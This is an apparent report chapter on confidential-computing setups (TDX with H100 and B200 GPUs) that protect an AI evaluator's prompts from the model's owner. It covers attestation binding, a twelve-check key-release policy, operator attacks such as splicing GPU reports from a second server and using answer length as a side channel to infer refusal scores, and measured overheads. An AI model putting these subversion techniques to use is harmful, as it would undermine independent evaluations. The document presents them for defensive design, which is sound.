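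An evaluator can do this with Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker that NVIDIA uses in its container design. Trustee can run on the evaluator's own computers, but by default NVIDIA's installation sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service for verification. According to NVIDIA's *Early Access* documentation, the attestation agent in the CVM also switches the GPU to READY, so the switch doesn't depend on a separate script.

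Intel Trust Authority is a cloud service that checks the CPU and GPUs in one request. As Intel (2026) describes it, client software collects a quote from the CPU and evidence from up to eight GPUs. Intel verifies the quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, checks the signature on NVIDIA's result and includes that result in its own signed token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, so an outage delays a test without weakening it. Users can replace the call to NVIDIA with a local verifier, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

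A token from Intel shows that a quote is genuine, but someone must still specify which image to expect. Patidar and colleagues use Intel's service to check authenticity, then have their own key broker compare the measurements with the expected values. An evaluator could do the same, or write the expected values into Intel's policy. The evaluator must trust Intel and NVIDIA to run their services honestly and to make sound chips. Census Labs, a security firm that tried this combination with an H100, found that the basic procedure worked as expected but objected to how much trust it concentrates in the two vendors.

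The draft from Kostal and colleagues, revised in July 2026, defines only a format for verdicts, and whichever service issues a token signs it. A single token contains separate results for the TDX hardware, the guest system and each GPU, plus an overall status. The draft is for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and its sample token includes a field recording that the guest meets Microsoft's own compliance baseline. If Microsoft operated the server and also issued the token, an evaluator that accepted the token would be trusting the operator. The token can include the raw evidence, which would let the evaluator repeat the checks, but the draft doesn't require this.

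The sample token also shows why checking only the overall status is not enough. Its status is "affirming", the favourable result, but it lists the CPU's security version as out of date and cites two Intel security advisories. The GPU's part lists the fuses and some of the firmware among the items for which the verifier found no reference values. The token is only an illustration, and a real service might use a stricter policy, but the format allows a favourable overall status despite both problems.

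The profile is a work in progress that expires in January 2027 unless renewed. Kostal and colleagues used different names for many of the guest fields as recently as May. The profile's trust model assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. A model too large for one GPU may need to share such data, so the profile doesn't yet fit the tests for which evaluators would most want it.

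### Two good reports from two machines

Suppose the operator has two servers. Server A runs a CVM with the agreed kernel and driver, but its GPU is in normal mode, so the host can read the GPU's memory. Server B has an idle H100 in CC mode with current firmware. The operator sends the evaluator the CPU quote from A and the GPU report from B. Both signatures are genuine and all the measurements match. The evaluator sends its prompts to A, and the operator reads them from the GPU's memory.

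The evaluator might try to prevent this by requiring the same nonce in both reports. Yeluri and colleagues do this in their design, in which Intel's service issues one nonce and the client passes it to the GPU's driver. A matching nonce shows that both chips signed after the service issued it, but not that they are in the same machine, because the operator can forward one nonce to two servers. Intel's documentation allows for a GPU server that is "local or remote". This design protects the user because the client runs inside the CVM and requests the evidence from the driver there, but the protection holds only if the evaluator has checked that the quote covers both the client and the driver.

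The SPDM session ties the report to the GPU that holds the session keys, but only the driver can rely on this. If the host redirected the whole session from A's GPU to B's, B's GPU would hold the keys and receive the data, which is safe. The evaluator is outside the session. It receives a signed GPU report, and nothing NVIDIA lists in that report identifies the CVM that requested it.

To extend the tie to the evaluator, software in the CVM can use the 64 bytes of the CPU's quote that it may fill as it likes. Asad and colleagues describe the equivalent on AMD processors, where the chip signs the launch measurement together with data that the guest chooses. Patidar and colleagues have the CVM collect the GPU's attestation result first and then put it into this field of the TDX quote. A full GPU report is much larger than 64 bytes, so in practice the field has to contain a hash, and the report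 itself travels alongside. A version that also ties in the evaluator's connection would be

*D* = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *pk* ‖ *R*)

where *n* is the evaluator's nonce, *pk* is a public key that the CVM generated at boot, *R* is the GPU's signed report and ‖ means joining the files end to end. SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. The evaluator receives *pk* and *R*, computes *D* itself and compares the result with the quote.

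If the values agree, the evaluator knows only that some software in a CVM with the quoted measurements had *n*, *pk* and *R* when it requested the quote. If that software accepted *R* from the network, the operator could have supplied B's report and the hash would still match. The hash ties the two chips together only if the measured image contains an agent that always gets *R* from its own driver, and a driver that runs the SPDM session correctly. So the evidence that the chips work together depends on the same software measurements that have to cover the kernel driver.

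In an evaluation, the owner's inference code runs in the same CVM. If that code can request a quote, it can fill the 64 bytes with its own public key and a GPU report from elsewhere. The CPU would sign the quote, and the launch measurements would still be correct. The agreed image must therefore allow only the attestation agent to request quotes.

The draft profile has an optional field, ear_all_submods_bound, for recording whether the parts are bound together. Its value is "true", "false" or "unknown". Its definition requires that the parts are "provably bound to each other" but prescribes no method of proving it. In the sample token the field is "true", but the GPU's nonce differs from the nonce for the whole token, so a reader can't confirm the binding from the nonces. An evaluator should require the field to be "true" and also ask the issuing service what it checked. Another field gives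 the purpose of the GPU's report, which helps an evaluator reject reports produced for a data centre's own management system, outside any CVM.

A correct binding can go out of date because the token describes the system only at the moment when the CVM collected the evidence. Kostal and colleagues therefore assume that the set of chips stays fixed after set-up and require the system to block any newly connected GPU. Patidar and colleagues repeat the whole procedure with a new nonce roughly every 72 minutes. They also tie each CVM to the IP address from which it first passed attestation, and block it permanently if the address changes. This makes moving the CVM harder, but an operator who controls the network could probably route a second machine through the same address.

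Hardware identifiers would be a firmer basis for joining the two attestations. An evaluator can use a TDX quote to find an identifier for the physical CPU platform, and NVIDIA's token includes one for each GPU. The evaluator could record these identifiers during a supervised installation and later reject any other combination. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes the stronger measure of tying the CVM's evidence to a separate security chip in the server.

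### An evaluator's policy for one H100

A verdict has an effect only if something depends on it, so the usual solution is to encrypt the valuable data and have a key broker release the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes this for a model provider that wants to protect its weights. An evaluator can protect its prompts the same way.

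In this example, the server has an Intel CPU and one H100, and the model's owner operates it. The two parties have built the CVM image from source and agreed on its measurements. The evaluator has encrypted its prompts with a key *K* and uploaded them, and *K* remains with a broker on the evaluator's own computer. The owner goes first. Its broker applies a similar policy and releases the key for the weights, and the agent in the CVM loads the weights and computes their hash, *h*. The agent then asks the evaluator's broker for *K*, and the broker makes these checks:

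1. The broker sends a new random nonce *n*, and the GPU's report must contain it. The CPU's quote must contain it too, as part of *D*. Without this check, the operator could resend honest reports from before it changed the machine.

2. The signature on the quote must lead back to Intel through valid certificates. Otherwise a simple script could produce a file with all the right hashes and no protected machine behind it.

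3. The quote's debug setting must be off. In debug mode, the host can read the CVM's private memory, although the chip is genuine and the software measurements may be exactly as agreed.

4. The CPU's firmware must have a security version that the evaluator accepts, with no open advisory that affects the test. If the broker reads only an overall status, it may miss a known hole, as the draft's sample token shows.

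5. MRTD and the runtime registers must equal the agreed values. If the broker skips this, the owner can start a kernel that logs every prompt, or an initramfs with an agent that approves any GPU.

6. The agreed command line must include the dm-verity hash, and the agreed initramfs must enforce it. The evaluator can confirm both when it reviews the image. Without them, the kernel could load a modified NVIDIA driver from an edited disk while every register still matched.

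7. The signature on the GPU's report must lead back to NVIDIA, and NVIDIA must not have revoked any certificate on the way. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields for each certificate's status and for whether the revocation answer itself is fresh. If the broker leaves out the revocation check, an attacker who has extracted one GPU's key can imitate that GPU indefinitely.

8. The driver package and VBIOS must be the versions that the evaluator chose, and every measurement must match. If the broker accepts any version that has a reference file, the operator can install an old release with a known flaw. If it tolerates a mismatch, a real change can pass as a harmless one. The temptation exists, because Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPUs may fail with a mismatch at record 9, which Google and NVIDIA are working to fix. Google's workaround begins with fully stopping the machine,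 and this is safer than a policy that ignores the record.

9. CC mode must be on, in its production form. Without this check, a genuine H100 with approved firmware could be running with its protections off.

10. There must be exactly one GPU, and the agreed software must refuse to use any other. Otherwise the operator could attach a second GPU in normal mode, and the inference program might send prompts to it.

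11. The broker computes SHA-512(*n* ‖ *pk* ‖ *h* ‖ *R*), which is the earlier formula with the hash of the weights added, and compares it with the 64 bytes in the quote. If it leaves this out, the GPU report can come from another server and the public key from anyone.

12. The hash *h* must equal the one to which the owner committed before the test. All the other checks can succeed on a machine that is running a different model.

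If every check passes, the broker encrypts *K* with *pk* and sends it, so that only the CVM can read it. The broker has to take *pk* from the message it has verified. If it simply sent *K* over the open connection, a program on the host could relay the CVM's genuine reports and keep the key. Once it has *K*, the agent decrypts the prompts inside the CVM and passes them to the model.

A broker that releases the key to a correct machine might also release it to an incorrect one, so the evaluator should first try the policy with a test key that protects nothing. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists suitable trials. The broker should release the test key to the approved CVM, but withhold it after somebody changes the firmware, the number of virtual processors, the kernel image or the disk, takes the GPU out of the required mode, or lets the reference data expire. An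 evaluator could add two trials for its own situation, one with a modified NVIDIA kernel driver and one with a valid GPU report from a second server.

The broker can't take *K* back after sending it. In NVIDIA's tests, disabling a key stops the service the next time it starts, but a machine that is already running may still have the key in memory. An evaluator with many prompts could limit the damage by encrypting them in batches under separate keys and repeating the policy, with a new nonce, before releasing each key. If the machine changed halfway through and the new reports showed it, the owner could learn the current batch but not the rest.

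## What researchers found on the encrypted path between CPU and GPU

Once the evaluator's broker has released its key, the prompts are in plaintext in the CVM's private memory. Because the model runs on the GPU, the prompts and weights have to cross shared memory and a PCIe connection, both of which the operator can read. If the encryption on this path has gaps, a correct attestation doesn't protect the data they expose.

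The main outside evidence again comes from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) and from the revised version presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, in which Gu and colleagues judge some of the findings more severely.

Their server had an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and SXM5 H100s, the type NVIDIA uses on its multi-GPU boards. They logged the drivers' messages inside the CVM. They also dumped shared memory from the hypervisor, as a dishonest operator could. They couldn't see inside the GPU or the closed-source CUDA user-mode driver, which programs use to copy data to the GPU and start work on it. Not seeing inside the driver is the bigger problem for an evaluator, because an inference program sends the weights and prompts through it.

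### A block of weights on its way to the GPU

Suppose the inference program has half a megabyte of weights in the CVM's private memory and asks CUDA to copy them to the GPU. As far as outsiders can reconstruct it, the copy goes like this:

1. The CUDA user-mode driver gets a session key from the kernel driver, which derived it from the secret it agreed on with the GPU during SPDM set-up.
2. The user-mode driver encrypts the block and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer, together with a tag that lets the receiver detect changes.
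3. A copy engine, a unit on the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext by direct memory access (DMA), which means that it reads the memory without the CPU's help.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes the plaintext to the compute protected region.
5. The GPU's processing cores read the weights from there.

The compute protected region is the part of GPU memory that the firewall closes to the host. It can take up most of the memory, and Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example. Once a processing core has accessed this region, the hardware blocks it from accessing any memory outside it. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore can't write plaintext weights to memory the host can read. Answers return by the reverse route, and the copy engine encrypts them before they leave.

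The evidence for these steps is uneven. The account of the steps inside the GPU comes from NVIDIA, while Gu and colleagues examined the CPU's side directly. The closed-source driver calls OpenSSL, a public encryption library, so they substituted a version that logged each call and matched the keys in the log to those from the SPDM session.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured transfers on a newer GPU, the B200. They copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the CVM and counted 17,505 decryption calls, covering 8.44 GiB in pieces of about 517 kilobytes. Since the calls cover slightly more than the data copied, the driver evidently encrypts bulk transfers in full, but some small item could still cross in plaintext. They also found that GPU traffic bypasses the Linux kernel's general-purpose staging buffer, which handled only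 the virtual disk and network. An auditor who inspected only that buffer would miss the GPU's traffic.

### Forty-four keys and their counters

From the SPDM session's shared secret, the H100's driver derives 44 keys:

| Engine | Keys | What they protect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies (2), small memory transfers (2), fault reports to the CPU (2) |
| SEC2 | 6 | An encryption key and a signing key each for applications, the kernel-level drivers and memory wiping |
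| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data: 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels |

The division limits the damage if one key leaks. A program that steals an application's key for one copy engine can't use it to forge commands to the GSP. The division doesn't limit what a compromised kernel driver could do, because that driver distributes the keys.

For encryption, NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Besides the key, each message needs an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that must differ from message to message. AES-GCM uses the key *K* and the IV to generate a stream of random-looking bits *S*, and combines it with the plaintext *P* bit by bit:

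*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, IV)

Here ⊕ gives 1 where the two bits differ. The algorithm also computes the tag from the key, the IV and the ciphertext.

The sender and receiver each count messages and take the IV from their own count. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver ignores any IV the sender supplies. If the host records the seventh message and sends it again in place of the tenth, the GPU checks it with the tenth IV, the tags don't match, and decryption fails. The same check catches messages the host dropped or reordered.

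A repeated IV under the same key would be unusually dangerous in an evaluation. The stream *S* would be the same for both messages, and it cancels out:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

If two blocks are encrypted with the same key and IV, an operator who records both ciphertexts and knows one plaintext can compute the other. A model owner who is also the operator knows the weights, so it could recover any block of prompts that shared a key and an IV with a block of weights. Nobody has reported such a repetition, but the design has to prevent it, because several channels can share one copy engine and its keys. According to Gu and colleagues, each channel has its own pair of counters. Counters on two channels that both started at zero would repeat the same values, so part of the IV presumably identifies the channel.

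NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for driver 580 support this guess. They list a known issue in which an application can crash when it runs out of IVs in Protected PCIe mode, where eight Hopper GPUs serve one CVM. A full 96-bit counter would not run out in a computer's lifetime, so the part that counts messages is presumably much shorter. Crashing is safer than restarting the counter from zero, which would repeat IVs.

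Changing the keys regularly would avoid the problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software rotates them automatically. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, August 2025, list key rotation as unsupported on Blackwell and in Protected PCIe mode, and warn that someone with administrator access could collect ciphertext and try to break the key. An evaluator can get new keys by restarting the CVM between tests, which is probably enough for a test that lasts hours or days.

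### What the operator can see

The host can look for secrets in the GPU's control registers and in shared memory. Gu and colleagues scanned the registers and found 1,042 fields that still returned values in CC mode.

The count of 1,042 is probably a lower bound, because the scan would have missed any readable register that contained zero, which looks the same as a hidden one. The scan also didn't test whether the host can write to the exposed fields. A few of their uses are known, such as setting CC mode and reporting the position of a queue. None of the findings connects an exposed field to prompts or weights.

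For shared memory, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the staging buffer "contains only encrypted data". *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of CPU and GPU enclaves, likewise describes all command buffers, GPU programs and data as encrypted on their way across PCIe. The experiments on the H100 support this for most of the contents but not for the structures around them:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can observe |
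| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and their results | Address table, queue positions, message headers |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | Duration, which varies with size |
| Fault reports | Failed memory accesses on the GPU | A pointer that moves with each report |
| Unified memory | Pages moving between CPU and GPU memory | Set-up commands, their queue and completion signals |
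| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | The commands, their tags and completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, answers and GPU programs | Largely unknown |

Gu and colleagues worked out the first row in the most detail. The kernel driver encrypts each command to the GSP and places it in a queue in shared memory. The queue's pages are scattered, so the driver also writes a plaintext table of 129 addresses that the GPU uses to find them. An attacker can easily find this table in the CVM's large memory because the table's first entry is its own address. The attacker reads the first 64 bits of each 4,096-byte page until the value matches the page's address.

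The attacker can use the table to follow the queue and read the header of each command. One field gives the number of pieces the command occupies. Gu and colleagues write that when this number is more than one, the attacker can infer the type of command with high accuracy. They recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions too.

The timing result is weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 small transfers between the CVM and the GSP over a CVM's lifetime, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, and size made little difference among the small ones. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but nobody has shown that this reveals anything about the model's input. The researchers propose making the transfers take constant time or adding random delays.

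The GSP encrypts each fault report, but the driver detects new reports by checking a pointer, which NVIDIA exposes through a register the host can read. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare. That seems right for an inference program that copies its weights once. A program that relies on unified memory to move pages on demand would probably fault more often, and the host could then learn more about its activity from the pointer.

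These leaks give the operator a partial record of what kind of management work the GPU is doing and when, but none of them contains prompt text or weight values.

Size and timing probably leak on the CUDA path too, and could matter more to an evaluator there. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as its plaintext. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the decoding process that Asad and Grunseid model, the CPU reads a small result back from the GPU at each step. An operator who counted these readbacks could estimate the answer's length. This reveals little in a multiple-choice test, but when a test asks for dangerous instructions, short answers are often refusals and long ones often aren't, so the operator might estimate the score without reading the answers. Running many prompts at once would weaken this signal, and padding every answer to a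 fixed length would remove most of it.

NVIDIA restricts timing measurements inside the CVM. CC mode disables the GPU's performance counters and, according to Asad and Grunseid, restricts CUDA's event timers to prevent leaks. NVIDIA's release notes say only that event timing is unsupported and might return in a future release. The host can still time the traffic with its own clock.

### What the operator might be able to change

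Anyone who can read shared memory from the host can usually write to it as well. A changed encrypted payload fails its tag check, but the exposed queue positions and completion signals have no such protection. Gu and colleagues describe several ways these could be misused but do not report carrying out any such attacks.

The first concerns the GSP's command queue. By changing the read and write positions, the host could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues write that this may partially undermine the integrity of execution. The message counters should limit the effect, because a repeated or late command should fail its check, and so should the commands after a skipped one. If so, the GPU would probably stop working.

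Unified memory needs a more complicated setup. Normally the driver writes commands into memory that the GPU can read, then signals the copy engine to start. In CC mode, neither the driver nor the GPU can access the other's protected memory, so the driver has to build a secure route. It first opens a channel to SEC2, whose commands it signs but doesn't encrypt. Through this channel it sets up 16 launch channels, each paired with a second channel that confirms progress, and places all their queues inside the protected region.

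Each launch channel then alternates between two lists of commands. The first is a fixed list that decrypts the next piece of work. The second runs that work and moves the partner channel forward one step. The partner then moves the launch channel forward two steps, back to the decrypting list. After set-up, the commands and completion signals in shared memory are encrypted.

The weak part is the first channel, whose queue and completion signals are unsigned and unencrypted in shared memory. An attacker could redirect SEC2 to the attacker's own commands, but SEC2 would reject them without a valid signature. The 2025 version of the study therefore classed this weakness as denial of service, which is outside the threat model. The revised version counts it as exposing the channel's fields and partially undermining the integrity of execution. The set-up commands contain no secrets, so the revised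 assessment concerns the correctness of the work more than the privacy of the prompts.

Memory wiping has a similar weakness. When a program frees GPU memory, the driver splits it into chunks and sends SEC2 a signed command to erase each one. SEC2 reports back after every chunk and again at the end. But SEC2 can only decrypt and verify, and none of the 44 keys protects messages from SEC2 to the CPU, so the host can alter these reports.

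If the host forged a final report before SEC2 had finished, the driver might give the memory to another program while it still contained old data. In an evaluation, the inference program would gain little from finding old prompts there, because it already handles the prompts. Leftover weights would be a greater concern if the evaluator could run its own programs on the GPU. The wipe at reset appears to be a separate mechanism, so the next customer shouldn't find any old data.

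A score could be wrong if the GPU skipped or repeated work and still returned plausible answers, though a failed or stalled run seems much more likely. An evaluator could check for skipped or repeated work with little extra compute by repeating some prompts at different points in the test, with the model's random sampling turned off, and comparing the answers.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their papers don't mention a reply. They noticed that older drivers signed wiping commands with the same key as other SEC2 commands, while newer ones use a separate key. NVIDIA has also created an encryption key for wiping that its driver doesn't yet use. Gu and colleagues speculate that this key may eventually protect the exposed commands, but nothing links either change to their report.

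### The path nobody could fully inspect

To study CUDA, Gu and colleagues wrote a small application that used the lowest-level functions available to allocate GPU memory, copy data and start a GPU program. They saw the user-mode driver fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. The driver then did most of its work without involving the parts they could monitor.

Gu and colleagues therefore reasoned about what the encrypted path ought to protect: the data, including weights; the compiled GPU program; the arguments and launch settings that the driver must send to start the program; and the command queues that tell the GPU when to begin. The arguments include memory addresses and dimensions, and the block of launch settings is called queue metadata. On an unprotected machine, the CPU writes both to the GPU in plaintext. In what they label as speculation, Gu and colleagues suggest that in CC mode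 the driver may encrypt both and have SEC2 fetch and decrypt them.

The Blackwell benchmark suggests a different route. Asad and Grunseid write that every launch crosses an encrypted command channel to the GSP, which they located by tracing system calls. In the H100 study, the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, which takes part mainly at the start and end of a CUDA session. The accounts could both be right if the route changed between Hopper and Blackwell or between driver versions. Asad and Grunseid exclude security from their paper's scope, so the paper describes the encryption but doesn't test it.

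The unknown part is small in bytes but could cause two problems, though no one has shown either. Dimensions sent in plaintext might reveal the length of a prompt, or reveal details of a model's design to an operator who doesn't own the model. If the host could change an argument without detection, the GPU might compute on the wrong data and return a wrong answer.

An evaluator with access to a similar server could test part of this without NVIDIA's source code. They could load weights and prompts that contain a distinctive pattern, run the model, and use the hypervisor to search all shared memory for it. Finding the pattern would prove a leak. If the search found nothing, that would still be direct evidence about the path that carries the secrets, though only for the data and software version tested. The test wouldn't detect manipulation.

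### Letting the GPU read CVM memory directly

With a staging buffer, the driver handles each object separately, encrypting it, signing it or leaving it open. Gu and colleagues point out that this raises the risk of leaving something unprotected. The planned replacement, which they call Trusted I/O, encrypts the whole connection in hardware and lets an approved GPU use private memory directly.

It combines three standards. SPDM authenticates the device and sets up keys, as it does now. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins and leaves a CVM. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe packets. Intel's CPU version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

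When the host assigns a GPU to a CVM, trusted components in the CPU and the GPU open a secure session. The CPU's component checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, packets on the link are marked as belonging to the trusted connection. On Intel machines, the TDX module controls which private memory the GPU can reach, while AMD machines record each device's permissions in a secure table. The IOMMU enforces the limits on both.

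Queues, headers and completion signals could then stay in private memory, where the host cannot read or change them. That should remove most of the weaknesses in shared memory, though someone watching the link could presumably still see when data passes and roughly how much. The new design might also make it easier to prove that a CPU and a GPU are in the same machine, because the CPU's trusted component takes part in the session.

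Trusted I/O also removes a protection. At present, the CPU lets the GPU access only shared pages, so a GPU with malicious firmware can't read the rest of the CVM's memory. With Trusted I/O, an accepted GPU can access private memory, which in an evaluation may hold prompts that the CVM hasn't yet sent to the model. Accepting a GPU by mistake would therefore do more harm than it does now.

The hardware was ready before the software. AnandP wrote in Intel's *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* that many Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, but that operating systems and devices probably wouldn't be ready until later in 2025. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the direct route requires a compatible CPU, a Blackwell GPU, and suitable firmware and drivers. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must also support the encryption. Their white paper describes the direct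 route as an available alternative in one place and as something for "the future" in another.

The evidence from 2026 favours the second description. Gu and colleagues report that, according to its release notes, NVIDIA's driver 590 supports only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. In June, Asad and Grunseid tested driver 595 on a server with Xeon 6 processors and B200 GPUs. These generations are supposed to support the direct route, but the data still went through staging buffers.

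Intel and NVIDIA present staging buffers as the current production solution. In *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, Ferron-Jones and Middleton name Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle as current users, and describe the hardware as ready for TDX Connect once the software matures. *CVM-Store*, an October 2026 paper on storage for confidential virtual machines, still described TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available". An evaluator who rents a confidential GPU machine in late 2026 should therefore expect prompts to go through a staging buffer.

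## Measured cost on one and several GPUs, from Hopper to Blackwell

CC mode slows a server because everything that passes through the staging buffers must be encrypted. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, most work lost much less than half its speed, although a badly configured server program can still lose more than a third. The size of the loss matters because an evaluation can occupy expensive GPUs for hours or days, and a model's owner would have a good argument for refusing CC mode if it halved a server's speed.

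### From one GPU to eight

A model's weights have to fit in GPU memory alongside the prompts being processed. One GPU was enough for the 2026 pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but a model with a terabyte of weights doesn't fit even in eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. GPUs that share a model typically exchange intermediate results over NVLink for every token. Those results are computed from the prompts, so NVLink needs protection as much as PCIe does.

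Hopper's CC mode at first allowed only one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe mode, which gives one CVM eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes restrict the mode to air-cooled servers with exactly this configuration, so a CVM can't use it with two or four GPUs. The mode encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic.

In the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose the data on NVLink. The respondent confirmed that it could and called the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", but listed some obstacles to such an attack. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is probably scarce. An attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might slow the link or corrupt data in a way the user would notice. These obstacles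 are weaker when the operator is the adversary, because the operator has the server and can practise on another one.

The switches also handle plaintext in this mode, so malicious switch firmware could copy it. The switches therefore have to attest too, and NVIDIA included measurements of their configuration when it released the mode. For an eight-GPU Hopper server, an evaluator needs the CPU's quote, eight GPU reports and four switch reports. The policy for one H100 would have to change so that the agreed software starts only if it finds exactly eight approved GPUs and four approved switches.

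Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, which works at or near the link's full speed, according to a respondent in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Software support came later. Nertney and Mandakolathur described up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one CVM in August 2025, but that month's release notes still limited each CVM to one. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s were working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers now list multi-GPU support for the B200 and the newer B300, but only if all the server's GPUs are assigned to a single CVM.

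It is less clear what Blackwell's switches must attest. NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide describes switch attestation only for Protected PCIe mode, which exists only on Hopper. Leaving the switches out would make sense if each Blackwell GPU encrypted its data before sending it and only the receiving GPU could decrypt it. A malicious switch could then delay or drop data but couldn't read it. NVIDIA's public documents don't specify where decryption happens. CC mode on Blackwell does block multicast, in which a switch copies one GPU's data to several others, but this is weak evidence that the switches see only ciphertext, because Protected PCIe mode also blocks multicast and its switches handle plaintext. An evaluator should get an answer from NVIDIA before leaving the switches out of its policy.

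### Whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory

Asad and Grunseid write that CC mode keeps the weights encrypted in GPU memory. On an H100, they are in plaintext there.

NVIDIA's documents are less clear about the B200. The August 2025 release notes have separate entries for the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for servers. Only the RTX PRO 6000 entry lists encryption of the traffic between the GPU and its "external video memory DRAM". A plausible reason is that the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are outside the GPU's package, where somebody could attach a probe to the wires, while the B200's memory is inside it.

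Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper mentions in passing keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". This is weak evidence that the B200 encrypts its memory, because the passage covers both Hopper and Blackwell. Taken literally, it would also apply to the H100, whose memory holds plaintext.

The B200 probably protects its memory the way the H100 does, without encryption. But a missing line in the release notes doesn't prove this, and Asad and Grunseid didn't test their claim, so an evaluator who depends on the answer should ask NVIDIA.

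The RTX PRO 6000 is also becoming easier to rent. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announces a preview of confidential machines with this card in every Google Cloud region that offers the ordinary version. It lists the CPU protection as AMD SEV, without specifying SEV-SNP. NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP because it also guards against tampering with memory, so an evaluator would need to check which one a given machine uses.

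### Paired runs on eight B200s

For Hopper, *Confidential LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from ETH Zurich, found that CC mode reduced an H100's throughput, the number of tokens it generates per second, by 4 to 8%. The loss shrank with longer inputs and with more prompts running at once. The study also tested Llama 2 models in TDX without a GPU. The loss on a single processor was less than 10%, so a small model could be tested without GPU attestation. On two processors the loss rose to between 12 and 24%, and the 70-billion-parameter version generated text more slowly than a person reads.

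Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 benchmark is the most detailed one for Blackwell. They ran each workload twice on one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s, using the same disks and GPUs. One run used a TDX virtual machine with CC mode on, and the other used a virtual machine without TDX and with CC mode off. The difference between the runs therefore includes the overhead of protecting the CPU but not the overhead of virtualisation.

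Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and benefits from low figures, but their paper reports bad results as well as good ones. It doesn't test whether the protection works, or measure how long attestation or CVM startup takes.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of CC mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, standard server program | 1 | 34 to 39% less throughput |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard server program | 1 | 1.7 to 2.8% less |
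| Qwen2.5-72B, patched server program | 1 | About 1% less in a typical run, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched server program | 4 | 1.5% less |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched server program | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% less, in two sessions |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model | 8 | Steps take 11% longer |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | Steps take 13% longer |
| Training the same 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | Steps take 24% longer |

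Asad and Grunseid summarise this as a loss of about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference and 10 to 13% for training, though the training range excludes the 8-bit result. Training overhead matters to an evaluator who wants to fine-tune the model, for instance to see how easily fine-tuning removes its safety training.

The loss is only 1 to 3% when answers are long. For the figures in the table, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters, 6 billion used per token) received 1,024-token prompts and wrote 2,048-token answers. With 256-token answers on eight GPUs, the loss rose to 14.4%. Many tests ask for a single letter or a short phrase, which is shorter than any answer in this benchmark. An evaluator running such a test should probably plan for a loss of 15% or more, though a test with short answers also takes less time to run.

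Small differences between these figures mean little. In the paper, two single runs with the same settings (eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers and 32 prompts at once) showed losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. The 2.8% and 3.6% in the table are more reliable because each comes from five repeats.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, from July 2026, advertises 98% of normal performance on the B300. For 1,024-token answers, its table shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts and 2.0 to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts. The losses average a little under 4% across all 14 settings, which is close to Asad and Grunseid's results for answers of similar length. But NVIDIA, too, has an interest in the outcome. Both teams used Intel CPUs, so comparable figures for Blackwell GPUs with AMD processors would be useful.

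For a test that takes ten hours on an unprotected machine, a 3% loss of throughput adds about 19 minutes, and a 39% loss adds more than six hours. CC mode reserves only 700 megabytes of the B200's 183 gigabytes of memory, and the GPUs draw no more power than without it.

### Why starting work on the GPU costs more

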